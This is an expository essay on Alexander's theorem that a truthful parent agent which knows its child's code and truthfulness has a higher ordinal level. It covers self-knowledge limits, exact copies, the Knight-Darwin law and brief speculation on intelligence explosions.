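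*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still includes the Gödelian argument against mechanism in its classification of objections to digital consciousness. But Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that his theorems alone do not refute mechanism, and the results of Reinhardt and Carlson strongly support that conclusion. A truthful machine cannot know both its code and its truthfulness, but this does not show that people are not machines, because nobody has shown that people can know both about themselves.

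### How much depends on the idealisations

A knowing machine knows every consequence of what it knows, which no real agent does. Koellner notes that some logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. But the self-knowledge limit does not depend on such sentences. The agent has to know only (a), (b) and (c), and D follows from them by the logic of "not" and "if" alone. A real agent could avoid the contradiction by listing (a), (b) and (c) but never listing D. Forgetfulness or lack of time might cause this, but it would hardly improve the agent's self-knowledge.

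Arithmetic matters only because it provides a sentence that refers to itself. Alexander and Pedersen show this with a version of the Knower paradox that uses no arithmetic or codes. Suppose that an agent knows p ↔ K(not p), so that p amounts to "I know that this sentence is false". If p were true, the agent would know "not p", and since it is truthful, p would be false. So p is false. An agent that knows it is truthful can work this out, so it knows "not p". But that makes p true, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if we still assume that the agent is truthful but no longer assume that it knows this.

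This also shows that an agent can know its own truthfulness only because its language is restricted. In Epistemic Arithmetic, K attaches to a sentence, as in K(1 + 1 = 2), but there is no formula "I know the sentence with number x". If there were, the diagonal lemma could produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and an agent that knew it was truthful would run into a contradiction even if it didn't know its code. Koellner cites results by Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason to the same effect. An agent that knows its code can refer to its knowledge by number, so it cannot also know that it is truthful.

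The remaining idealisation is certainty. Gödel allowed that we might know with "empirical certainty" that a program equivalent to our own mathematical reasoning is correct, by testing many of its results, though we could not know it with mathematical certainty. The proof of the limit likewise allows an agent to be confident in its own truthfulness, as long as it does not treat that confidence as knowledge. Suppose an agent is certain of (a) and (b) and 99 per cent sure of (c). Since D follows from the three sentences, the agent should be at least 99 per cent sure of D. If it lists only what it is certain of, it can leave D off the list, and D is true. But if it lists everything it is at least 99 per cent sure of, it lists D, and D is false.

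Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI systems that may decline to answer. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They show that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, a system A always finishes and is asked whether programs stop. One such program asks A whether the program itself stops, runs for ever if A answers that it does, and otherwise stops at once. Answering that the program stops would make A wrong, so if A is accurate, it never gives that answer, and the program stops. People who trust A can prove that the program stops, but A cannot give that answer, so A is not human-level.

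They also replace accuracy with a weaker requirement. If A answers "halts" with probability p > 0, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. For any A that meets this requirement and always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet A always declines to answer about it. Here p is how often A answers "halts" when it makes random choices, not the confidence it reports, so the result does not rule out Gödel's empirical certainty.

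The result also does not show that people reason better than A. People prove that the program stops by assuming that A is accurate, which A cannot safely assume about itself. If a person's reasoning could also run as a program, somebody could write a similar program that consults that person, and A might be able to prove that this program stops when the person could not.

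## The theorem that a parent must exceed its offspring

The self-knowledge limit concerns only what an agent knows about itself. A truthful agent can know the code and the truthfulness of a different agent, and a parent that designs its child seems well placed to know both. The theorem behind the puzzle about copies, published by Alexander in 2019, is that a truthful parent with this knowledge has a greater ordinal than its child. A line of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next must therefore end.

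### Counting past the finite numbers

Ordinals number the positions in a sequence, even one that continues after infinitely many items. Suppose we write all the even numbers and then all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, ..., 1, 3, 5, .... The even numbers take up positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number 1 comes after all of them, at the first infinite position, called ω (omega). Then 3 is at position ω + 1, and 5 is at ω + 2.

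If a third endless list followed the odd numbers, it would start at position ω·2, and a fourth would start at ω·3. The first position after infinitely many such lists is ω². The ordinals continue through ω³ and ω^ω to ε₀, the first ordinal α that satisfies α = ω^α, and beyond. For any set of ordinals, there is a least ordinal greater than all of them.

There is no largest ordinal, but every descending sequence of ordinals eventually stops. Suppose we start at ω and keep moving to smaller ordinals. The first move must be to a particular finite number, say a million, and then at most a million moves remain. From ω·2 we might move to ω + 1000 and take a thousand moves to reach ω, but then we have to choose a finite number again. We can't say in advance how long such a descent will take, but it must stop because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endless descent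 would be a collection without one. Fractions can descend for ever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...

### Programs that stand for ordinals

A program can stand for an infinite ordinal although its text is finite. Alexander's system of notations begins with a program that stops at once and outputs nothing:

```
End
```

This program stands for 0. The next one outputs the text of that program and then stops, and it stands for 1:

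```
Print('End')
```

The program `Print('Print('End')')` stands for 2, and so on. (In a real programming language, the inner quotation marks would need special treatment.) Writing these programs one at a time gives only finite ordinals, but their texts follow a pattern that a loop can produce:

```
Let X = 'End';
While(True) { Print(X); Let X = "Print('" + X + "')" }
```

On each pass, the loop prints X and then wraps another print command around it. It therefore outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, ... and never stops. The loop stands for ω, the least ordinal greater than all of these.

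A program stands for ω + 1 if it prints the text of this loop once and stops. If we replace `End` in the loop with the loop's own text, the new program prints notations for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, ..., so it stands for ω·2. A program that repeats this replacement forever, printing notations for ω, ω·2, ω·3, ..., stands for ω².

The general rule is:

> A program is an **ordinal notation** if everything it outputs is an ordinal notation. Such a program stands for the least ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for.

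A program with no outputs satisfies the rule automatically, which gives this apparently circular definition a starting point. A quine outputs only itself, so the rule alone would let us either count it as a notation or exclude it. Alexander therefore defines the notations as the *smallest* set of programs that obeys the rule. This excludes quines, which can't stand for ordinals because any such ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

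The same contradiction shows that no program can list all the notations and nothing else. Suppose a program P did. All of P's outputs are notations, so P is a notation too, and P must output itself. But a notation stands for a greater ordinal than any of its outputs, so P's ordinal would be greater than itself.

More generally, if a program P outputs only notations, then P is itself a notation, and P does not output itself. For example, the loop that stands for ω prints notations only for finite ordinals. Similarly, a program that outputs exactly the notations a truthful agent knows is also a notation, but the agent does not know that it is one. A second agent that has the first agent's code and knows that the first agent is truthful can find this program and recognise it as a notation. Alexander's theorem uses this observation to compare a parent with its child.

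### Ordinal level and total endorsement

For the proof, Alexander replaces program texts with numbers. A number n is an ordinal notation if every number in W_n, the set that program number n lists, is an ordinal notation. This definition simplifies the system in Kleene's 1938 paper. In the agents' language, O(n) means "n is an ordinal notation", K₁(φ) means "the parent knows φ", and K₂(φ) means "the child knows φ".

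The *ordinal level* of a truthful agent is the least ordinal greater than all those whose notations the agent knows to be notations. An agent that knows nothing about notations has level 0. One that recognises only the finite notations, such as `End` and `Print('End')`, and recognises all of them, has level ω. To raise its level, an agent has to list the sentence O(n), because printing the program n is not enough. The definition requires truthfulness because an agent that lists O(n) when n is not a notation claims an ordinal that does not exist.

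A parent *totally endorses* its child if it knows two things about it:

- The child's truthfulness: K₁(K₂(φ) → φ), for every φ.
- The child's code: for every formula φ(x) there is a number n such that K₁(∀x (K₂(φ(x)) ↔ x is in W_n)).

The condition about code requires that, for each property the language can express, the parent knows some program that lists the numbers the child knows to have that property. This is slightly weaker than knowing a single program that produces the child's whole list.

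Each agent must also know one axiom about notations:

∀y (∀x (x is in W_y → O(x)) → O(y)).

In words, if everything that program y outputs is a notation, then y is a notation. Alexander calls this "rudimentary knowledge of ordinals". It is very little knowledge, since the axiom does not refer to ordinals, and an agent that knows it could still think that every number might be a notation.

### The proof

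> **Alexander's theorem.** Suppose that two truthful computable agents both know the axiom about notations. If the parent totally endorses the child, the parent's ordinal level is greater than the child's.

1. The parent knows the child's code. In particular, it knows of some program P, with number n, that P outputs exactly the numbers the child knows to be notations: K₁(∀x (K₂(O(x)) ↔ x is in W_n)).
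2. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that whatever the child knows to be a notation is one: K₁(∀x (K₂(O(x)) → O(x))).
3. It draws the logical conclusion that everything P outputs is a notation: K₁(∀x (x is in W_n → O(x))).
4. By the axiom, it concludes that P is itself a notation: K₁(O(n)).
5. Since the parent is truthful, it is right about P, and P does output exactly the notations that the child knows. P therefore stands for the least ordinal greater than all of theirs. By definition, this is the child's level.
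6. The parent knows that P is a notation, so the parent's level is greater than P's ordinal, which is the child's level.

Suppose, for example, that the child recognises only the finite notations and so has level ω. The parent works out that some program outputs exactly these notations, and recognises that program as a notation for ω. The parent's level is then at least ω + 1.

The parent never runs the child. In the less technical version that Alexander published in 2020, the parent writes a general program that would run any given agent and print the notations it lists, then pastes the child's code into it. Pasting in the code is only text editing, as in the s-m-n theorem. The proof would still work if the child were far too slow or complicated for the parent to simulate. Alexander compares this to functional programming languages such as Haskell, in which programmers can combine functions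 without executing them.

Unlike the proof of the self-knowledge limit given earlier, this one uses no sentence that refers to itself. Constructing such a sentence takes arithmetic, so Alexander leaves addition and multiplication out of the agents' language to emphasise that his theorem doesn't need Gödel's method. (Agents that know arithmetic can still satisfy the theorem.)

*An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (Walsh 2021) does something similar for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Walsh's version concerns theories about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such a theory T has a *proof-theoretic ordinal*, the least upper bound of the lengths of the orderings that T can prove to be well-ordered. Walsh describes an ordering of exactly this length, which T cannot prove to be well-ordered. He then shows that T could prove this if it could prove that all its theorems of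 a certain kind are true, so T cannot prove that they are all true. He finds self-reference opaque, and replaces the standard proof of one of his lemmas because it uses the recursion theorem.

The theorem assumes that the parent knows it is truthful, but Alexander's proof never uses this assumption, so the result also covers parents that doubt their own truthfulness. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) states a version in which the parent doesn't need to trust the child on every subject. The parent only has to know which program lists the child's notations and that the child is right about them.

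The converse of the theorem is false. One agent can have a higher level than another without knowing the other's code or that the other is truthful. The higher agent may also not know everything the lower one knows. For example, an agent that recognises a notation for ω² but has never considered prime numbers has a higher level than one that knows a great deal about primes but recognises only notations for finite ordinals.

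### Why a line of endorsed successors must end

There is no infinite sequence of truthful agents in which every agent knows the axiom about notations and totally endorses the next. By the theorem, each agent's level in such a sequence would be greater than the next one's, so the levels would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

This corollary concerns only agents that know each other's code and truthfulness, not their ordinal levels, so it stands even if ordinal level turns out to be a poor measure of anything interesting. It also came first. Alexander (2011) announced in a seminar talk, *Well-foundedness of machine knowers*, that there is no infinite sequence of truthful machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, provided that the machines can comprehend computable ordinals.

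A sequence of agents can continue for ever if each agent endorses the one *before* it, so that the levels rise. Given a truthful agent that knows the axiom, we can write a second agent that also knows the first one's code and knows that the first is truthful. The second agent starts from truths, so everything it deduces is true. A third agent can then endorse the second, a fourth can endorse the third, and so on.

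If we take the first million of these agents in reverse order, we get a million generations in which each agent endorses its successor. So the corollary sets no general limit on the number of generations. Even for a single founder, we may not be able to state a limit in advance. An agent of level ω + 1 might have a child of level ten or of level ten million, and the number of possible further generations depends on the child's level.

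The corollary would be false without the axiom about notations. *Self-referential theories* proves this for theories that can express statements about arithmetic and about each other, but have no symbol for ordinal notations. Alexander first shows that endorsement can follow any ordering that a program can list and that has no infinite descending sequence. For every such ordering, one can assign a true theory to each position so that each theory states that those below it are true and gives the codes of all the others.

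He then argues by contradiction that the same must be possible for some ordering with an infinite descent. Otherwise, an ordering would have no infinite descent exactly when suitable true theories existed for it. We could then define "has no infinite descent" using only arithmetic and the notion of arithmetical truth, which is known to be impossible. So there are infinite sequences of true theories in which each endorses the next, although the proof does not produce an example.

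Logicians have found the same contrast between ordinary mathematical theories. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program can produce an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. Walsh (2021) reports in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that such sequences exist, but that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, for any of them, that each theory proves the next one consistent. The known examples use artificial theories. The theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to be ordered by strength with no infinite descent, and nobody has fully explained why.

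Proving a theory consistent only rules out contradictions. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) considers a stronger relation, in which one theory proves that all of another's theorems of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." are true. Claims that an ordering has no infinite descent have this form. The paper shows that there is no infinite sequence of theories in which each proves this about the next, provided that the theories contain a certain modest amount of mathematics and their theorems of this form are true. Both here and in Alexander's corollary, the descent must stop because each member of the sequence affirms the truth of what the next one claims about ordinals.

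### The Knight-Darwin law

Charles Darwin noticed that plants which normally fertilise themselves still cross with others occasionally. For example, a storm may damage the part of a plant that encloses its pollen. He concluded that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations, and that an occasional cross with another individual, perhaps only at long intervals, is "indispensable". Biologists named this principle the Knight-Darwin law, after Darwin and Andrew Knight. In modern terms, there is no infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next.

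Alexander points out that his corollary has almost the same form. To extend the result from endorsement to parenthood, he assumes that an agent that creates a child without help knows the child's code. He finds a similar idea in Gödel, who said that a creator must know all the properties of his creatures, since they have only those he gave them. Given this assumption, a line of truthful agents cannot continue forever if each is the sole creator of the next and knows it to be truthful. If the line does continue forever, some of its members must have had more than one creator, each of whom knew only part of the code.

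The two laws hold for different reasons, however. Darwin's principle is a generalisation from observation and applies even to plants, which know nothing about their seeds, whereas Alexander's is a theorem about knowledge. A parent that did not know its child's code, or was unsure whether the child was truthful, could satisfy every other condition of the theorem and still have an endless line of single-parent descendants.

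Alexander draws some speculative lessons for artificial intelligence. If machines need each other's help to keep reproducing, research on multi-agent systems becomes more important, and a wide variety of agents might be more robust than a single design. But people who fear losing control of such machines might want to limit the variety, or build only one.

The 2019 paper also uses the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. If a designer normally knows its product's code and knows it to be truthful, then on this measure even the first step fails. But the argument depends on the validity of this measure. Without it, the argument shows only that the process stops after some finite number of generations, which offers little reassurance because that number has no general limit.

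A child can be much faster than its parent, or better at practical problems, and still have a lower level. Alexander compares such a line of descendants to the hydra in a mathematical game by Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris. When the player cuts off a head, the hydra may grow many new ones, but it always dies eventually if the player keeps cutting. The usual proof assigns an ordinal to each stage of the game and shows that every cut lowers it, even when the hydra grows.

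### Whether ordinal level measures intelligence

Alexander calls an agent's ordinal level its intelligence, mainly because naming larger and larger ordinals seems to require pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. Anybody can continue the sequence ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3, but reaching ω·2 requires seeing the pattern and writing a loop for it. Repeating that loop gives ω·3 and ω·4, and reaching ω² requires seeing the new pattern. An agent that has found a notation by some technique can presumably repeat the technique, so going beyond everything the technique can reach requires a new idea. Alexander conjectures that each of these jumps requires strictly more intelligence than the ones before it, but he calls the conjecture informal and does not try to prove it.

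He also compares the measure to a ladder. A ladder with a top rung is a poor test because it cannot distinguish agents that reach the top easily from those that barely reach it. Even an endless ladder is of limited use if many agents can climb it without limit, which is his criticism of a measure by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. The ordinal notations have neither problem because no program lists all of them. Every agent therefore fails to recognise some notations and cannot get a perfect score, whereas a program written specially to pass an IQ test can get one.

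Ordinals also avoid a distortion that real numbers would introduce. An agent might design an endless series of sub-agents, each clearly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the designer. If intelligence were a real number, and "clearly more intelligent" meant at least one point higher, the sub-agents would eventually overtake the designer, whatever its score. This would be purely an artifact of the number system. With ordinals, the sub-agents can have levels 1, 2, 3, ... while the designer stays at ω, which is above them all.

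The obvious objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so two agents may each be more intelligent than the other in some respects. Alexander agrees, but replies that psychologists study IQ scores despite this. He also accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems and bad at ordinals, but he expects a generally intelligent machine to be able to attempt any well-defined task, including one about ordinals. Some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, so he suggests explaining the definition to the agent before the test.

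A more serious weakness of his argument from creativity is that it concerns *inventing* notations, while the definition counts every notation an agent knows, whatever the source. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts ε₀ as an ordinal because its mathematics professor said so, and this knowledge counts in full. We could also write a trivial program that lists O(n), for some n that stands for ε₀, together with whatever follows logically. This program would have a higher level than any agent that had reached ω² by itself, even though all the creativity would be ours.

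An agent can also know a very hard truth and gain almost nothing on this measure. Let M be any program that needs no input, and consider a program that runs M and then, if M stops, prints a quine. If M never stops, this program outputs nothing, so it is a notation for 0, like `End`. If M stops, the program outputs something that is not a notation, so it is not a notation itself. To know that the program is a notation, an agent must therefore know that M never stops, which may be an extremely difficult mathematical truth. But the program stands only for 0, so recognising it raises the agent's level no further than recognising `End` does.

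Proof theorists have known about this problem since Turing. As Walsh recounts, Turing considered adding to a theory the statement that it is consistent, then doing the same for the enlarged theory, and so on along the ordinals. He proved that any true statement of the form "program M never stops" can be proved by stage ω + 1, if we choose the right notation for ω + 1. Turing said that this result was of no value for discovering truths, because the truth of the statement is built into the choice of notation. Georg Kreisel later showed that the consistency of any reasonable theory can be proved using a strange enough description of ω. The size of an ordinal is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to recognise a particular notation for it.

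Proof-theoretic ordinals, which Alexander's measure resembles, are also insensitive to new axioms that are true sentences of arithmetic. Adding Fermat's Last Theorem to a theory as an axiom, for example, leaves the theory's ordinal unchanged.

Ordinals are better justified as a measure of one particular kind of mathematical strength. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic from the assumption that there is no infinite descent below the ordinal ε₀, and logicians have since found corresponding ordinals, called proof-theoretic ordinals, for many stronger theories. Pakhomov and Walsh rank theories without using these ordinals, by which theories prove the soundness of which others. A theory that proves no other theory sound has rank 0, and any other theory has the smallest rank greater than the ranks of all the theories it proves sound. For theories above a certain strength,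 this rank is exactly the proof-theoretic ordinal, so the ordinal measures how much other mathematics a theory can prove sound.

That is still far from intelligence in the everyday sense. Alexander says that he does not claim to have found the one true measure, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

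## Whether an exact copy refutes the theorem

An exact copy looks like a counterexample to the theorem, because the parent wrote the child and yet has the same ordinal level. Written out in full, the objection has five steps:

1. By the recursion theorem, a program can print its own code.
2. The copy runs the same code as the parent, so it lists the same sentences and has the same level.
3. The parent wrote the copy, so it knows the copy's code.
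4. The parent knows that the copy is truthful.
5. By the theorem, the parent's level is therefore greater than the copy's, which contradicts step 2.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but they don't refute the theorem by themselves. A parent must exceed its child only if it totally endorses the child, so the objection also needs steps 3 and 4. In his paper on the Knight-Darwin law, Alexander anticipates the objection and rejects step 4. He replies that an agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself. The self-knowledge limit rules this out. The reply is not circular, since Reinhardt proved the limit without using ordinals.

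The reply covers agents that know their own code, but an agent can print a copy of itself without this knowledge. By the recursion theorem, every computable agent, even one that knows nothing, has a program that lists what the agent knows and, when given an added command, prints its own code instead. A complete answer to the objection must therefore also cover agents that do not recognise their own printout.

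### The same verdict from ordinals alone

In his 2019 paper, Alexander restates Reinhardt's result: an idealised computable agent cannot totally endorse itself. For agents that know the axiom about notations, this also follows from the ordinal theorem, without using Reinhardt's result. The theorem's proof doesn't require the parent and the child to be different agents, so one agent can be both. If that agent totally endorsed itself, its level would be greater than its own level, which is impossible.

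Following the proof through shows where the contradiction comes from. Suppose that a truthful agent knows both its code and its truthfulness.

1. Because it knows its code, it knows of some program P that P outputs exactly the notations the agent recognises.
2. Because it knows that it is truthful, it knows that everything P outputs is a notation.
3. By the axiom, it concludes that P is a notation too. The agent now recognises P.
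4. But P outputs every notation that the agent recognises, so P outputs P.

No notation can output itself, but P does, so P is not a notation and the agent was wrong to list it as one. Unlike a quine, which a programmer designs to reproduce itself, P outputs its own code only because the agent recognises P.

In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander describes this as a new form of the argument associated with Lucas, Penrose and Reinhardt, for machines that know some basic facts about ordinals. Like the proof of the self-knowledge limit, it uses only a small part of what the agent knows about itself, here which program lists the notations it recognises and that it is right about those notations. The contradiction would follow even if the agent were unsure about the rest of its mathematics.

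So the copy is not a counterexample. Its level equals the parent's, so the theorem implies that steps 3 and 4 of the objection cannot both be true. This holds whether or not the parent recognises the copy, because the theorem does not assume that the parent knows anything about its own code. In general, a truthful parent that knows the axiom cannot totally endorse any truthful agent that also knows the axiom and has a level at least as high as the parent's.

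### Four agents and one printout

What the agent already knows about itself determines which of the two steps fails. Suppose a truthful agent with program e prints e. The table shows what four such agents can know about the printout. All four know arithmetic and draw logical conclusions.

| Agent | Can it know whose program the printout is? | Can it know that the printout lists only truths? |
|---|---|---|
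| (a) The parent, if it knows its own code | Yes, its own | No |
| (b) The parent, if it knows that it is truthful | No | No |
| (c) The parent, after an outsider tells it which code it had until then | Yes, its own earlier program | Yes, on further assumptions |
| (d) An outside observer with a different program | Yes, the parent's | Yes |

Alexander discusses copying only in case (a). The reasoning about copies in the other cases is not in his papers, although it uses results that he and others proved about self-knowledge.

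#### (a) The agent knows its code

In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there was anything paradoxical about a machine that knows its own program completely (quoted in Horsten 2005, *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*). Alexander's machine, built with the recursion theorem, shows that there need not be, as long as the machine does not also know that it is truthful.

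Such an agent lists "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ" for every φ. It can also prove by arithmetic that the text it printed is e, so it knows that the copy has the same text and the same knowledge set as itself. It also knows that the copy is right about any given sentence if and only if the agent is right about that sentence. But it does not know that they are both always right.

#### (b) The agent knows that it is truthful

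Alexander defined an agent by listing everything that follows from his axioms. This agent knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ. A version of it can print its own code, e, but the self-knowledge limit prevents it from knowing that e is its own program.

Even if the agent doesn't realise that it is program e, it cannot know that e lists only truths. The sentence D from the proof of the limit is true if and only if program e never lists it. Suppose the agent knows "if program e lists D, then D". It can then reason that if e lists D, D is true, and so e does not list D. Therefore e does not list D, and D is true. The agent adds D to its list, without needing to know which program it is. But the agent is program e, so e lists D, and D is false.

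The agent therefore knows that "everything I know is true", but cannot know that "everything program e lists is true", although both statements are about the same list. Perry's amnesiac in the library has a similar problem.

*God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003), a reprint of Paul Benacerraf's 1967 reply to Lucas, contains a related argument. Benacerraf assumes that he can prove only truths, and that he can prove this about himself. He concludes that if he is a machine, he cannot find out which one, and cannot recognise that another machine has the same program as he does, even if he never identifies that machine with himself. Suppose he could read the other machine's program and prove that he can prove everything it can. He could then prove, as a statement of arithmetic, that the machine is consistent. But the machine can prove whatever he can, so it could prove its own consistency,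 which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent machine can do.

Benacerraf stresses that this depends on how the machine is presented to him. The description must reveal the program. If he gets a black box he may not open, he has no reason to think he could work out the program from its output.

Suppose that the agent in case (b) learns from a reliable source that a sealed box contains an agent with the same knowledge as itself. It can conclude that the agent in the box is truthful, because it knows that it is truthful itself. It can keep knowing this only while it does not know which program is in the box. If it opened the box and read the program, it would have to give up some of what it knew or else list a falsehood.

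#### (c) An outsider tells the agent its code

Suppose next that the agent does not know its code, and an outsider correctly tells it, "you are program e". This statement becomes false once the agent accepts it. Before the outsider spoke, the agent's list lacked at least one sentence of the form "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ". Call one such sentence S. The agent now lists S, but program e does not, so "I know S if and only if program e lists S", which the outsider's statement also implies, is now false. The agent's new list comes from a different program, which combines e with the outsider's statement. If the agent prints e now, it copies the program it was before the outsider spoke.

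The outsider can avoid this by announcing the code that the agent will have once it has accepted the announcement. The recursion theorem provides such a code, as it did for the machine that knows its own code. In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander remarks that any suitably generic machine "can be taught its own code and still remain true". An agent taught its code in this way is in case (a). The method does not work for an agent that already knows it is truthful, because of the self-knowledge limit.

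Alternatively, the outsider can say "until now, you were program e". This is about the earlier agent, so it stays true whatever the later agent learns. To endorse its earlier self, the later agent must also know that the earlier one was truthful. The outsider might tell it so, or it might work this out for itself from two other pieces of knowledge:

- It is truthful now.
- It still knows everything that it knew before.

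Whatever the earlier agent knew, the later one knows too, so it must be true. The second assumption needs care with sentences that contain "I". If the earlier agent listed "I do not know S", the sentence was true then but would be false if the later agent said it, so the later agent has to read "I" as referring to its earlier self. Sentences about numbers or ordinal notations do not have this problem, and they are enough for comparing levels.

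If the later agent remains truthful and both agents know the axiom about notations, the theorem applies with the later agent as the parent. If the earlier agent had level ω, for example, the later agent has at least level ω + 1. It gained this level by learning about its past, but it still does not know its present code.

This combination of knowledge is consistent. Alexander constructs a sequence of true theories in which each theory includes statements of its own truth and of the codes and truth of all earlier theories. The later agent can therefore know that it is truthful and fully endorse its earlier self.

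#### (d) An outside observer

An observer with a different program can know which program the parent runs, that the printout matches it, and that both parent and copy are truthful. Alexander is such an observer of the machine that knows its own code, since he proved that everything it lists is true. If the observer is a computable agent to which the theorem applies, its level must be higher than the parent's.

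The parent and the observer can know each other's codes, as in Alexander's families of theories that include statements of each other's codes. The parent can also know its own code, but only the observer knows that the parent is truthful.

The observer cannot simply share its assurance with a parent that knows its own code. If the parent knew both that the observer is truthful and that the observer knows the parent is truthful, the parent would conclude that it is truthful itself, which contradicts the self-knowledge limit. So the parent cannot know both.

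### An endless line of copies

The corollary to the theorem implies that a line of agents in which each totally endorses the next must end. This is compatible with the fact that a program that prints its own code produces a child that does the same, and so on without end. To see why, we can start with an agent that knows its own code, as in case (a), and give it a command for printing itself. We can also add the axiom about notations to its list. The axiom is true whatever the agent knows, so adding it does not make the agent untruthful, provided that the recursion theorem supplies a code to match the longer list.

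Most of the theorem's conditions hold between each agent and the next. Both agents are truthful and computable, and both know the axiom. The parent also knows the child's code, because it knows that the child is program e. But it does not know that the child is truthful, which the theorem also requires. This condition fails in every generation because all the agents know the same things. Their levels form a sequence such as ω, ω, ω, ..., which can go on forever because it never descends.

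A line of agents that know they are truthful, as in case (b), can also be endless, but a different condition may fail. A parent that knows which text it printed cannot know that its child is truthful. If it instead knows only that the child is an exact copy of itself, it knows that the child is truthful but doesn't know the child's code. Both kinds of parent can occur in one line of descent if the parents keep what they know about their children separate from the lists they share with them.

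If the agents' language has no symbol for notations, some endless lines of endorsement exist, but no two agents in such a line can have the same list. An agent that knows arithmetic and endorses another agent with the same list would reach the contradiction about the sentence D, as in case (b). Arithmetic is therefore enough to rule out endorsement between exact copies, but ruling out every endless line of endorsement also requires the axiom about notations.

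### Doubting a copy and vouching for it

A parent that cannot know that its copy is truthful still has no particular reason to doubt the copy. In case (a), the parent can accept a sentence φ from the copy if the parent has already proved φ, because "if the copy lists φ, then φ" follows logically from φ. The copy lists the same sentences as the parent, so this applies to everything the copy will ever list.

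By Löb's theorem, the parent knows "if the copy lists φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that the parent itself lists. An exact copy lists the same sentences, so the parent lacks this assurance only for sentences that the copy will never list, but it does not know that the copy will never list them.

Artemov's separate proofs for each number leave a similar gap, because a machine may be able to rule out each possible proof of 0 = 1 without being able to prove that none exists. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that giving the machine a concept of truth for its formal system does not close this gap, because the machine then reasons in a larger system, and the concept does not apply to reasoning that uses it.

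The gap has a practical effect if the copy gets ahead of its parent. Suppose the copy has run for a year longer than the parent and has listed a sentence φ that the parent has not reached. The parent can check the record of the copy's run, so it knows that program e lists φ. Since it knows that it is program e, it can conclude "I know φ". To conclude φ itself, it would need "if I know φ, then φ", which it does not have until it has proved φ. It has to wait until it reaches φ by its own reasoning, which it eventually will because it is running the same program.

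## What the theorem assumes, and how offspring can surpass a parent

An exact copy has the same ordinal level as its parent, but other children can have a higher one. A program that lists nothing has level 0, yet it can print the code of an agent that recognises notations for every ordinal below ε₀. This does not conflict with Alexander's theorem, because the theorem applies only if the parent totally endorses the child, and an agent that lists nothing endorses nobody. The theorem restricts more capable parents only if they would normally meet its conditions. To meet them, a parent must know the child's code, know that the child is truthful, draw a few conclusions from these facts, have a way to talk about ordinals, and keep up with whatever the child learns later.

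### Knowing the child's code

Alexander assumes that an agent that creates a child on its own knows the child's code. This holds even if the parent finds the child by searching through millions of candidate programs and releases the winner without reading it, as long as the search is deterministic and the parent knows how it works. The parent can then write a program that carries out the search and runs the winner. That program lists exactly what the child lists, so the parent knows a code for the child, which is all the theorem's proof requires.

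A parent that uses random numbers may know only that its child is one of k programs. Alexander argues in his 2020 paper that the parent's level is still higher than the child's. If the parent knows that the child is truthful, it must know that all k candidates are truthful, because otherwise the child might be an untruthful one. It also knows the code of every candidate, so its level exceeds all k of their levels. A million coin tosses can give a child a very high Kolmogorov complexity, but they cannot raise its level above that of a parent that knows every possible result to be truthful.

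The argument works if the parent's confidence comes from examining the candidates, but it could have another source. Suppose a coin flip selects the child from two programs the parent cannot judge. A reliable observer sees the result and tells the parent that the child is truthful, without saying which program it is. The parent now knows that its child is truthful and knows the code of both programs, but it does not know that either particular program is truthful. In this case the theorem does not limit the child's level.

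### Two parents with secrets

The exception Alexander gives is joint authorship. Two agents write a child together, and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, but if they trust each other, both can know that the child is truthful. The theorem then doesn't apply to either parent, and the child may have a higher level than both.

For example, suppose one parent knows that if program a is a notation, then so is program b, where b stands for a much larger ordinal than either parent has reached. The other parent knows that a is a notation but has never considered b. Each parent writes what it knows into the child, and the child concludes that b is a notation.

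If the first parent now reads the other half of the code, it learns that a is a notation and reaches the same conclusion about b. It then also knows the child's full code, so by the theorem its level rises above the child's. The secrecy therefore only stops the parents from catching up and adds nothing to what the child knows.

The child's level may still be limited. If a single earlier agent created both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, that agent's level exceeds the child's. The parents have secrets from each other, but the agent that wrote them both knows those secrets. Alexander suggests that the Knight-Darwin law might extend to grandparents, so that there could be no infinite line of organisms in which each is the only grandparent of the next. He leaves open what level the descendants of the first machines people build could reach, given what those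 first machines were like.

### A child that learns, and a child that is fast

A parent may know its child's code at creation but lose track of it afterwards, because the child learns from the world. In 2019 Alexander replied that a machine has made only finitely many observations by any given time, so we could tell the parent exactly what the child has observed before asking them both to list what they know.

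The theorem's claim that the parent exceeds the child therefore applies to a parent that has received the child's report. If the parent has received nothing since the child left, it may well be behind the child.

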